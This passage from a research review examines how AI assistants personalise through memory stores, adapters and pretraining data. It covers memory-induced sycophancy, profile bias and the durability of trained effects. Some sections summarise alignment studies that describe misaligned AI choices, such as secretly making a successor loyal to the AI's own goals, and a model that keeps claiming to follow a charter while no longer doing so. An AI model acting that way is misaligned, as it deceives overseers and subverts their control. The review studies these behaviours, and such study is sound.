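Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0. On the moral questions, a warning that memories may contain misconceptions cut switching from 41.0% to 26.5%. Including the assistant's messages in the extraction cut it to 20.3%, and replacing the notes with a summary of the whole conversation cut it to 12.8%. The last two changes also slightly improved scores on a separate memory test, while the warning slightly lowered them. But when the assistant's messages were included, Mem0 often recorded the assistant's correction as something the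 user believed, and the summaries had no way to replace outdated information.

Even a complete record can mislead a model. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 74% of factual questions correctly without memory, 62% with the user's full past dialogue, and 56–63% with each of seven memory systems. In another task, the model had to follow verified evidence over a conflicting memory, such as a user's fondness for a laptop with worse specifications. One memory system always retrieved both the evidence and the memory, yet a small Qwen model using it was right only 26% of the time.

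*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found that all three models tested answered fewer factual questions correctly when given more of a user's history. In a simulation, small models that learned facts from a larger model were also 10.5% less accurate on average when the larger model had a user's history. The small models stood in for human learners, so whether people would also learn less is an open question.

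### User profiles and other people's feelings

A user's profile can distort a model's judgement of someone else. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding, after removing questions whose answers might reasonably vary with a person's background. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly gets a promotion, and the correct answer is that he feels joy. In the paper's illustration, a model picks pride for Kevin if its memory describes a privileged user and relief if it describes a disadvantaged one.

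Adding a profile significantly changed the scores of 11 models, usually for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% without a profile, 80.1% with privileged users' profiles and 77.4% with disadvantaged users' profiles. Either kind of profile lowered its score by more than 10 percentage points, while the gap between the two kinds was less than 3. However, one model improved with either kind, and another did better with disadvantaged users' profiles.

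Fang and colleagues then used DPO to train two small models to prefer correct answers that ignored the profile. The gap between the two kinds of user shrank from 5.5 to 2.3 points and reversed in one model, and shrank from 1.7 to 0.4 in the other. However, both models became worse at following instructions, by 4.1 and 2.1 points.

### Whether people prefer answers that use their records

In most of these studies, researchers decided in advance when a model should use a record. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead relied on the judgment of the people the records described. Its 87 participants supplied recent ChatGPT requests and memories of their own, then compared pairs of answers to those requests, one written with their memories and one without. Depending on the version, the prompt told the model to use memories only when they would meaningfully improve the answer (conservative),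 when relevant (ordinary) or whenever possible (aggressive).

| Instruction | Preferred the answer without memory | Preferred the answer with memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 40.6% | 43.3% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary | 41.9% | 38.7% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive | 49.3% | 34.6% | 16.2% |

The results also varied by model. Under the ordinary instruction, participants preferred answers that used memory by 48.1% to 36.5% with Claude Opus 5, but preferred answers without it by 59.5% to 30.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had selected pairs in which memory made a large difference, so the figures don't describe typical requests. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time.

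Automatic judges were a poor substitute for the participants. In comparisons where participants had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time. A developer who tunes an assistant to score well with such a judge could make it use memories more than its users want.

### Fewer notes or better decisions

The simplest remedy is to make it harder for any note to affect an answer. Pulipaka and colleagues did this by giving the model only memories whose similarity to the request exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.6 cut intrusions from other parts of the user's life from 50% to 0%, and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%, so the strictest setting was almost the same as having no memory.

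General warnings involve a similar trade-off. Xiang and colleagues gave models the full dialogue and warned them to use memory only when appropriate. The warning improved DeepSeek's results by 31.6% when memory conflicted with evidence, but it lowered results by 13–21% across systems when the user wanted personalisation. Asking "Are you sure?" made results worse on average. The instruction in BenchPreS did much less harm, perhaps because a formal letter makes it fairly obvious which preferences are unsuitable.

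Other remedies try to improve the decision about whether to apply each note. Jang and colleagues had the model label the preferences in a separate step, before it received any writing request. On the formal letters, Gemma's leakage score fell from 9.4 to 1.1, while its score for following suitable preferences stayed at 8.2. The improvement was smaller on Feng and Gan's everyday requests, where leakage fell from 8.3 to 5.2. The extra step also takes time and computing power.

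Feng, Gan and colleagues have the model consider what the user would have written if they had wanted each possible kind of answer. If Mara had wanted a brutally frank letter to a widow, she would probably have said so. Her plain request is therefore evidence that she didn't want one. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, this method handled every preference correctly in 73% of cases, compared with 48% for an ordinary prompt and 13% for a reminder to check whether each preference was relevant.

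Sun and colleagues use a classifier to predict when a user's history is distorting a factual answer, then subtract the change that the history caused in the model's internal state. This is close to turning memory off for those questions. With one Llama model, factual accuracy rose from 17% to 81%, but accuracy on questions that needed the history fell from 47% to 38%. A version that made smaller adjustments when the predicted risk was low achieved 75% and 46%, respectively. Both versions require access to the model's internals.

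Even a system that judges relevance well has to decide how sure it should be before using a note. If wrongly applying a note does *c* times as much harm as wrongly leaving it out, the system should apply the note only when the probability that it belongs is above *c*/(1 + *c*). If a cruel line to a widow is nine times as bad as a letter that doesn't sound like Mara, the threshold is 90%. For a possible peanut allergy, where wrongly leaving the note out could be a hundred times as bad as wrongly applying it, the threshold is about 1%. A single similarity cutoff or a general instruction to be cautious can't suit both notes. Mara could make the decision easier by stating the scope in her note, for example "Be blunt when I ask for comments on my own drafts."

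## Fidelity: direct comparisons of the routes

A model can match Mara by predicting what she would choose, writing the way she writes, or giving her answers she likes. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. A model might correctly predict that she will pick the blunter of two reviews but be unable to write a useful review. A model that imitates her perfectly might write reviews of her draft that she has no use for, because she already knows what she thinks of it.

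Each target needs its own test. Researchers can check a prediction against the person's actual choice, compare a generated text with one the person wrote, or ask the person which answer is better. The first two tests require only existing data. Asking people costs more, so researchers often use simulated users instead. Kirk and colleagues asked real people in PRISM-X, and their results look very different from those of tests that use existing data.

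### Which model people preferred

Two years after the original PRISM project, 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models without knowing which was which. The generic model was Llama 3.1 as Meta released it. The pooled model was tuned with ordinary DPO on everyone's PRISM choices, and the personalised model was tuned with personalised DPO, with vectors for each participant. The prompted model was an untuned Llama with a description of the participant in its input. For some people, this description contained only demographic facts such as age, gender and employment, while for others it also included a profile GPT-4o wrote from their ratings, conversations and stated wishes.

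Each person completed four rounds, in which they talked about anything they liked, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. They wrote an opening message, saw a reply from each of four models and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and named the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

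| Model | First choice after one reply | Rating compared with generic | Weekly price compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | | |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

If people had chosen at random, each model would have won 25% of the time. Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the generic one, but tailoring the model to the individual added little. Pooled fine-tuning achieved about three quarters of the personalised model's lead in the ratings. The remaining 1.5 points were statistically significant, but the difference was borderline in opening choices and not significant in final rankings.

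Even those 1.5 points may not all come from matching the model to the person, because the personalised model also had a different training loss and ten extra vectors in its input. A stricter test would be to load another participant's vectors and check whether the ratings fell.

Kirk and colleagues mostly report the prompted models' poor results together, describing the differences between the versions as minimal. But the versions with a written profile had an average rating of 59, compared with 52 for those with demographic facts alone. The personalised model averaged 65, which implies that the generic model averaged about 59. The profiles therefore seem to have made little difference, while the demographic facts may have made the answers worse.

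### Longer and more flattering answers

The fine-tuned models also wrote longer opening replies, averaging 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted ones. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a person would choose the reply. The table uses that figure to estimate how much length alone would have changed each model's odds of being chosen over the generic model.

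| Model | Observed odds | Odds expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | 1.46 | 1.25 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| Prompted | 0.80 | 0.82 |

By this rough estimate, length accounts for nearly all of the prompted models' disadvantage and most of the pooled model's advantage. Kirk and colleagues' own statistical adjustment for length is consistent with this. The personalised model kept a significant lead over the generic one on every measure they checked, while the pooled model's lead shrank more. Individual tailoring may therefore matter more than the raw results suggest. However, if people preferred longer replies because they were more useful, adjusting for length removes part of a real benefit.

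GPT-5.4 then graded the models' conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy (including flattery and excessive agreement) by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (such as claiming shared experiences or acting like a friend) by 0.63 and specificity by 0.46. People gave higher ratings to answers with more of each trait, even after adjustment for length. Multiplying each increase by its association with the ratings gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These are correlations, but they suggest that people mainly rewarded useful detail and that flattery also raised ratings.

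Mara would probably notice the flattery. If most people's choices train a model to praise users, her vectors have to counteract that tendency. The experiment also measured only immediate reactions. Kirk and colleagues warn that traits people reward in a short conversation could harm them over months of use, for example by making them emotionally dependent on the model.

### Simulated participants

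Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics, stated wishes and description of their values. When GPT-4o read the person's four real conversations and ranked the models, it picked the person's favourite in 40.1% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. When it held its own conversations instead, it picked the favourite in 32.3% of trials. Participants weren't perfectly consistent themselves, since the model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first in 68.8% of trials.

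Averaged over all participants, the simulated rankings correlated almost perfectly with the real ones (0.98 and 0.99), but averages can hide large errors about individuals. The simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the first-listed model top in 44.9% of trials and the last-listed model top in only 7.2%. Real people favoured no position nearly as strongly. Because the researchers shuffled the order, the simulated users' bias largely cancelled out in the averages, but it still made individual rankings wrong.

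The simulated users who read the real conversations also reversed the order of the top two models, preferring pooled fine-tuning to personalised. The simulation was therefore wrong on the comparison that matters most for personalisation, which makes it hard to know how much weight to give earlier results for personalised DPO that relied on GPT-4o to play the users.

Simulated users also raised different topics in conversation than real people did. They tended to bring up well-worn policy debates such as universal basic income, whereas real people also asked about abortion, immigration and recent news. Newer simulation methods may do better, since this one only gave an older model a description of each person.

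### What the four models could not test

PRISM-X compares only some forms of the three routes. Its fine-tuned models had 8 billion weights and its largest prompted model had 70 billion, so all of them were small compared with current commercial assistants. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with stronger models. The prompted models received the same profile of a person whatever that person asked, so the experiment did not test whether a search could find the right note for a request.

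Stored facts also had little chance to help with the topics discussed. A note about Mara's diet could determine whether a dinner plan is useful to her, but it would rarely improve a conversation about politics. The experiment can't show how pretraining compares with the other routes, because none of the models had been pretrained both with and without the participants' writing.

### Retrieval against adapters on LaMP

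*Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) found a large advantage for retrieval. It used LaMP, a benchmark made from people's past papers, film tags, reviews, headlines, emails and tweets. Three of LaMP's seven tasks test whether a model can predict a person's choice. In the other four, the model writes a short text, which is scored by how many words it shares with a reference text, usually what the person wrote.

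The researchers started with FlanT5-XXL, a model with 11 billion weights. For retrieval, they put four items from the person's history in the input. For fine-tuning, they trained a separate adapter on each person's history. The table gives the best result for each method, with word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Items per person | No personal data | Adapter | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
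| Choose the paper an author cited | 84 | 50.2% | 50.6% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Choose a person's tag for a film | 87 | 35.9% | 36.0% | 43.0% | 43.1% |
| Predict a star rating (average error) | 185 | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Write a headline (overlap) | 205 | 17.6 | 17.8 | 20.3 | 20.4 |
| Write a paper title (overlap) | 88 | 47.8 | 47.8 | 48.3 | 48.1 |
| Write an email subject (overlap) | 56 | 33.5 | 34.3 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
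| Paraphrase a tweet (overlap) | 16 | 44.9 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 46.0 |

On average, retrieval improved on the model without personal data by 14.92%, adapters by 1.07% and the two combined by 15.98%. Using adapters with retrieval added only about one percentage point to the improvement from retrieval alone.

Part of the gap comes from the adapters' training task. In the citation task, an author's history contains titles and abstracts but no examples of choosing a citation, so the researchers trained the adapter to write an abstract from a title. Retrieval put the titles of the author's other papers next to the question, which gave the model direct evidence of what the author works on.

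The adapters also had little data to learn from. In five of the seven tasks, they helped more when a person's history had more items. Retrieval tended to help less as histories grew, perhaps because the search had more irrelevant items to choose from. Adapters helped most with email subject lines, and Salemi and Zamani suggest this is because the emails were private, so the model had probably never seen them. The other datasets came mainly from public sources that may have been in its pretraining data.

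A history can also contain text that the person didn't write. In the paper-title task, adapters made results worse for 18 people, and 17 of them were not the main author of most papers in their histories. Training on these papers may have taught the model the co-authors' habits. Mara could have a similar problem if an editor has heavily rewritten her published essays.

### Why another LaMP test favoured adapters

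*PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on five LaMP tasks. Adapters beat retrieval on four of them, and retrieval won on citations. On film tags, accuracy rose from 33.6% without personal data to 43.6% with retrieval and 53.3% with an adapter.

Both studies used LaMP, so the amount of data per person can't easily explain why they disagree. Zhang and colleagues retrieved a person's most recent items, while Salemi and Zamani's best method chose a suitable search for each request, but this difference may matter less than the starting models. Without personal data, Llama chose the right citation from two papers 44.7% of the time. That is worse than guessing, so it may often have failed to answer in the expected form. Its headlines also scored well below FlanT5's. An adapter could improve such a model just by teaching it what an answer should look like,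 which it could also learn from another person's history.

Zhang and colleagues tested this possibility by swapping people's histories. They used posts from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. Given a post and almost 50 replies, the model had to find one that had persuaded the author. The test had 133 posts by 41 people.

The researchers' full system, which includes an adapter and a written profile, scored lower when given somebody else's history, so at least part of its benefit was personal. Scores fell most with the histories of people who had similar posts but could still differ in which arguments persuaded them. This suggests that fitting Mara's model to essayists like her could be worse than fitting it to someone with nothing in common with her. With a very different person's history, scores fell less and the system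 still beat the model without personal data, so some of its benefit came from the general method.

### When preference fine-tuning fails

Preference fine-tuning gave poor results on the Change My View posts, although it had produced the most popular models in PRISM-X. Zhang and colleagues scored each method by averaging several measures of how highly the model ranked the persuasive reply. Llama scored 26.6 without personal data and 26.3 after DPO on the person's own reactions to replies. An adapter trained directly to pick the persuasive reply scored 31.2.

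This may be because the two tests measured different abilities. DPO changes which answers a model tends to write, and in PRISM-X people judged the answers the models wrote. In the Reddit test, the model had to identify a reply that somebody else had written. A model could learn to write arguments that suit Mara without getting better at picking the most persuasive argument from a list, although Zhang and colleagues say the failure needs more study.

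### Combining adapters and retrieval

Adding retrieved posts to an adapter had mixed results. The average score on the Reddit task rose for four of six models, including Llama 3.1 (from 31.2 to 32.2), and fell for two, including a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (from 30.2 to 28.7). On LaMP, the combination beat the adapter alone on four tasks, but accuracy at tagging films fell from 53.3% to 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of memory sometimes conflict.

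Their full system adds a reasoning step, in which the model writes a summary of the user and works through the question before answering. This raised Llama's score to 34.1. The researchers left retrieved posts out of this version because including them lowered its scores.

Whether a combination helps may depend on how varied a person's history is. *Fast and Accurate* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this variety by turning each item in a history into a vector, taking the item in the densest cluster as the centre, and calculating how similar the other items were to it, with an adjustment for outliers. The paper also proposed a method that trains an adapter only on the items nearest the centre and keeps the rest for retrieval. When a new request is close to the centre, the model answers without searching. The table gives accuracy on film tags for three of the paper's nine groups of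 ten people, using Llama 2 with 7 billion weights.

| Person's history | Adapter | Retrieval | Both on the full history | Split between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most varied | 52.7% | 59.4% | 57.8% | 60.9% |
| In between | 55.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 66.9% |
| Most uniform | 68.0% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 69.2% |

For people with the most varied histories, combining retrieval with an adapter trained on their whole history gave worse results than retrieval alone, while for those with the most uniform histories, the adapter alone did slightly better than retrieval. The figures for the split method are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried nine ways of dividing each history and the table gives only the best result. But the split method still did best when they used the same proportions on four other LaMP tasks. It also answered 14–47% faster than the strongest alternative in tests on individual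 users.

Yang and colleagues found that within groups of similar variety, the amount of data had little effect on which method performed best. This partly conflicts with Salemi and Zamani's finding that adapters do better with more data. But Yang and colleagues' main tests used the people with the largest histories in each group, so their results may not apply to people with only a few items.

For Mara, a split might mean training an adapter on hundreds of annotated drafts and keeping the note about fish in a memory store. A single remark about food would have little effect on an adapter trained mostly on drafts, but a search could still find it when she asks for a recipe.

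### Looking up facts and drawing conclusions

Retrieval has its clearest advantage when a passage contains the answer. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, compared fine-tuning with retrieval on factual questions about subjects with Wikipedia pages, including many obscure ones. They either fine-tuned twelve models on questions and answers generated from the pages or let the models retrieve the pages. Retrieval did much better, especially for the least popular subjects. Combining the two methods did at least as well as retrieval alone in all but one case.

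A question about what a person thinks may have no single passage that answers it. Nayudu and colleagues compared fine-tuning and retrieval on such questions in a small test with three public collections of personal notes. For each collection, they fine-tuned TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on 100 questions and answers and tested it on 50 more. The retrieval system gave three passages from the notes to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much stronger model, to write the answer. Gemini also judged which system's answer was better, with no labels showing which system had written each.

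Retrieval won 59%, 40% and 56% of the comparisons in the three collections. It did best on questions about style, winning about two thirds of them. But on questions that required drawing conclusions from several notes, such as what the author values, the fine-tuned model won 25 out of 30.

This result is plausible, because three passages may not reveal a pattern that runs through hundreds of notes, but the evidence for it is weak. The two systems used very different models, and Gemini judged the answers after writing half of them. Both choices would tend to favour retrieval, which makes the fine-tuned model's success more surprising. That model, TinyLlama, also had a final training loss of about 5. If that is the usual average per token, it typically gave the correct next token a probability of less than 1%, so it had barely learned the training answers. Nayudu and colleagues work for a company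 that develops fine-tuning methods, and they describe the test as good enough for an internal decision but not for publication. A fairer test would use the same model for both systems and have the people who wrote the notes judge the answers.

### Predicting an individual's behaviour

Training a model to be a better assistant can make it slightly worse at predicting people's behavior. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. The tasks included deciding whether strings such as "bunkpunk" were real words. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to the response the participant made.

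Pretrained models predicted the responses better than versions that had also gone through post-training. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason, but among Qwen models it grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. Binz and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because post-training teaches models to give correct and helpful answers, while people often rely on shortcuts and make mistakes. Post-training doesn't have to make predictions worse, since Centaur, a model fine-tuned on transcripts of this kind, predicted people better than its starting model even on new tasks.

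A pretrained model might therefore be a better starting point than an assistant for predicting what Mara would write in reply to a bad review, though the assistant would give her better advice on how to reply.

Binz and colleagues also described each participant to the models in a short interview format, with details such as age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire results. This barely changed the predictions, by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. The transcripts already included the person's earlier responses in the same experiment, which may have been more informative than their age or nationality.

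Longer interviews seem to give a model much more useful information about a person. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person. Its answers matched theirs 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Simulations based only on demographic facts did worse. A two-hour interview with Mara, for example, could explain why she hates congratulations, which a list of her age, nationality and education would not reveal. But the study tested prediction, mostly of survey answers, so it doesn't show that a model with the same interviews would write replies that people liked.

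## Durability: further training, new models and changed minds

A model that suits Mara today may not suit her in two years. Its developer may train it further or replace it, and a record about her can then stop affecting the model's responses even though it is still true. Mara may also change, and the model can keep responding based on a record that no longer describes her.

### Two tests of later training

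A page in the pretraining data matters to users only if its effect survives post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) reports one controlled test of this, using documents about AI systems rather than people. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. One model's data included synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions and behaved well. The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to the AI's own goals.

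The added documents cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, they fell from 40% to 6%. The models trained with and without the added documents then went through the same post-training, with about 2 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When the researchers told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with the documents made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the other model.

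Post-training can also reverse an effect. Training another model on documents about AIs behaving badly raised its rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%. After post-training, it made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model.

A smaller experiment found much less durability. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to make the 8-billion-weight assistant version of Meta's Llama 3.1 more compassionate towards animals. They trained one adapter on about 2,500 documents and another on a similar number of questions and answers, all favourable to animals. Then they trained both models further on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. The table shows scores on their test, in which another model grades written answers to 26 questions.

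| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The first model learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the second from 0.19 million, so the initial gap is not a fair measure of what documents can do. The gap could also have closed without the compassion disappearing, since both models had trained on material favourable to animals. The document model's fall from 77% to 52% is clearer evidence of loss. Some of the effect lasted. In a separate comparison with a model trained on documents about urban density, the animal documents also increased compassion towards humans, and that difference remained after further instruction training.

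### Why one effect lasted and the other faded

The amount of text is an obvious possible explanation. Tice and colleagues used over 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, about a thousand times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh. But they also tried adding only 500 million tokens, in the last 1% of training before post-training. After post-training, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time with these late documents, compared with 13.2% when documents appeared throughout. The late documents' effect lasted even though the post-training conversations contained about eight times as much text, so a text doesn't have to appear early in training to have a lasting effect.

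Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from those of Tice and colleagues because they added documents to a finished assistant, while Tice and colleagues added them before post-training. However, in another experiment Brazilek and Tidmarsh started with the pretrained model, and supervised fine-tuning still greatly reduced its compassion score.

The subject of the later training seems to matter more. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) tested a pretrained Llama model that had learned from 3,000 documents about compassion for animals. The model initially scored 60.2% on a newer version of the test. After training on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, it scored 35.7%. When trained on 5,000 coding examples instead, it scored 65.2%, not significantly different from its initial score. The model, the documents and the use of adapters were the same in both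 cases. The helpfulness examples also lowered the model's score on a broader test of moral reasoning, from 58.0% to 46.4%, so part of the loss may come from a general change in how it answered. The main comparison used only 30 questions.

These effects may have faded because the models were small and the researchers trained only adapters. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of larger models, with up to 110 billion weights. They used an invented world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. They trained the largest model on 190 million tokens about a charter that sets out which crew should get each job, regardless of price, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's crew was also the cheapest. In later assignments where the charter's crew was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter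 90% of the time.

Baines and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed so that the cheaper crew won, contrary to the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it could still recite the rules about as well as before and still claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit. Here, later training caused the gap between knowing the rules and following them, and asking the model about the charter would not have revealed the change.

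So more text, larger models and full-weight training don't guarantee durability. The explanation that fits best is that durability depends on whether later examples conflict with what the documents taught. The post-training that Tice and colleagues used included safety examples, which at least didn't reward misaligned choices. But no single experiment varied all of these factors, and the tests differed, since choosing between two actions is easier than raising a concern unprompted in a written answer. Other evidence is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of their constitution documents survived reinforcement learning, while Baines and colleagues cite OpenAI researchers who found that midtraining effects tended to disappear when a model learned to reason.

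Mara's wish not to be congratulated is vulnerable to post-training. Ordinary post-training data is likely to contain many answers that congratulate and encourage people, which conflict with her page. Because these answers concern other people, a model could in principle learn both the general habit and her exception, but nothing in post-training rewards it for preserving that distinction.

### Reverting towards pretraining

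Fine-tuned behaviour is fragile in its own way. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models are elastic: after fine-tuning, a little more training can send them back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They derive this by treating a model as a program that compresses all its training data at once. Further training disturbs the model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

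|*D*₁| · Δ₁ = |*D*₂| · Δ₂

Here |*D*₁| and |*D*₂| are the sizes of the two datasets, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in how well the model fits them. Two springs joined end to end behave the same way, because the softer one stretches more under the same force. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, further training disturbs the fine-tuned behaviour 10,000 times as much as it disturbs the pretrained behaviour.

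The experiments support the direction of this claim but not its exact size. Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each to imitate the others. Training a model toward an earlier version always gave a lower loss than training it toward a later one, though sometimes only slightly. In a second test, they fine-tuned models on up to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews lost their positive tone faster. Larger models and those with more pretraining also lost it faster at first. Because the negative reviews were the direct opposite of the earlier training, this test doesn't show how quickly unrelated training would erase a preference.

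*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites findings that behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to remove through post-training than the reverse. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that mixing some post-training data into pretraining helps that data's effects persist when a user fine-tunes the model again.

Mara's page is not safe from further training just because it was in the pretraining data. In the spring analogy, the amount of data behind a behaviour protects it, and her writing is a tiny part of a large corpus. Her views would gain that protection only where many other texts express them too, which is least likely for the views that make her unusual. An adapter trained on her drafts has far less data behind it than the model's general behaviour, but nobody else's data goes into it, so it faces this threat only when someone trains it again.

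A faint trace of a single page can last through later training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) examined documents that the open model OLMo 2 was trained on once, during midtraining, and measured the statistical evidence of that training. About nine tenths of the average effect remained after all of post-training. However, these documents became harder to tell from others. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, accuracy fell from 0.77 to about 0.70. The documents with the strongest traces before post-training were often not the ones with the strongest traces afterwards. Such a trace shows only that the model was trained on a page, not that it will act on what the page says.

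### When a new model replaces the old one

A memory store holds text, which any language model can read. For example, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the same written memories to five different models in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*. Mara's note about fish would likewise survive a change of model, as long as the service keeps the store or lets her take a copy. If the service also changes the network that turns texts into vectors for searching, it has to recompute the vectors, but it can do that from the saved notes.

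The new model may still use the note differently. For example, the models Yoon and colleagues tested varied widely in how often they put unsuitable preferences into formal letters.

An adapter is harder to move to a new model, because training chose the numbers it adds for one particular set of weights. If the new model's matrices are 5,120 numbers wide instead of 4,096, the addition is impossible. If the matrices have the same shape, the program can add the numbers, but they were chosen to adjust the old model's weights. The ten personal vectors in PRISM-X have the same limitation, because they work only with the model that was trained to use them.

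There is an exception for models that share a starting point. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, train an adapter on a pretrained model and then add the resulting change to the version that has been through post-training. They call this grafting. If θ stands for all of a model's weights and Δ for the change, the result is

θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base)

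The right-hand side starts with the pretrained model, adds the new training and then adds the change that post-training made to the original model. This only approximates repeating post-training, because it assumes that post-training would have changed the altered model in the same way.

Grafting worked fairly well for facts. The researchers used documents that presupposed invented companies and products, and the grafted version of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights put the chance that these were real at 98%. Training the finished assistant directly gave 95% but did more damage. That model also put the chance that Harry Potter was real at 55%, compared with 25% after grafting and 1% originally. Behaviour did not always transfer so well. On a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the behaviour described in the documents scored 27 out of 100 before any modification, 43 after grafting and 75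 after direct training.

In tests on OLMo 3, grafting kept its advantage at every stage of post-training, so one adapter can serve several later versions of a model. A service might keep Mara's adapter through several updates this way, although nobody in this study tried it with a person's record. If the developer pretrains a new model from scratch, she or the service must train a new adapter, which is possible only if somebody has kept the examples.

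| Where the record acts | Updated version of the same model | New model pretrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Memory store | The text carries over | The text carries over |
| Adapter | May carry over, perhaps with a weaker effect | Needs new training on saved examples |
| Pretraining data | The update starts from the same weights, so some effect may remain | Returns only if the developer uses the text again |

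Mara's page can affect a new model through pretraining only if the developer finds it again or still has an old copy, keeps it after filtering and removing duplicates, and trains on it enough for the model to learn something. The effect could end if the website goes offline, or if a new quality filter excludes the page while it is still online. Widely quoted writers depend less on any one page because their words also appear elsewhere.

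### Noticing that a record no longer holds

Mara will not always announce a change. If she asks how to sleep better and mentions that a blood test found too much mercury, an assistant should now be wary of suggesting tuna, even though she hasn't said anything about dinner.

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios of this kind, each set within up to 150,000 tokens of conversation. In half, a later remark gives a new value for the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for an apartment in Portland. In the other half, the change affects a different fact, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg.

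The researchers tested each scenario in three ways. They asked directly whether the old fact still held, asked a question that assumed it did ("Since the user rides a bike every day..."), and made an ordinary request whose answer depended on it, such as planning a week's commute. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for changes to the same fact and the second is for knock-on effects.

| System | Direct question | Old fact taken for granted | Ordinary request | Overall |
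|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 53% / 22% | 1% / 1% | 24% / 8% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised a change when asked about it, but it accepted the premise of most questions that assumed nothing had changed. Mara is likely to ask questions like these, because people don't recheck their habits each time they speak. If she asks for her usual tuna recipe a week after the blood test, a helpful answer would mention the mercury.

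Most of these errors occurred even though the search succeeded. LightMem, a memory system, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions that were based on the old fact, but the model still got 99% of those cases wrong. The problem began when the system stored the new remark. It had access to the old memory in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update.

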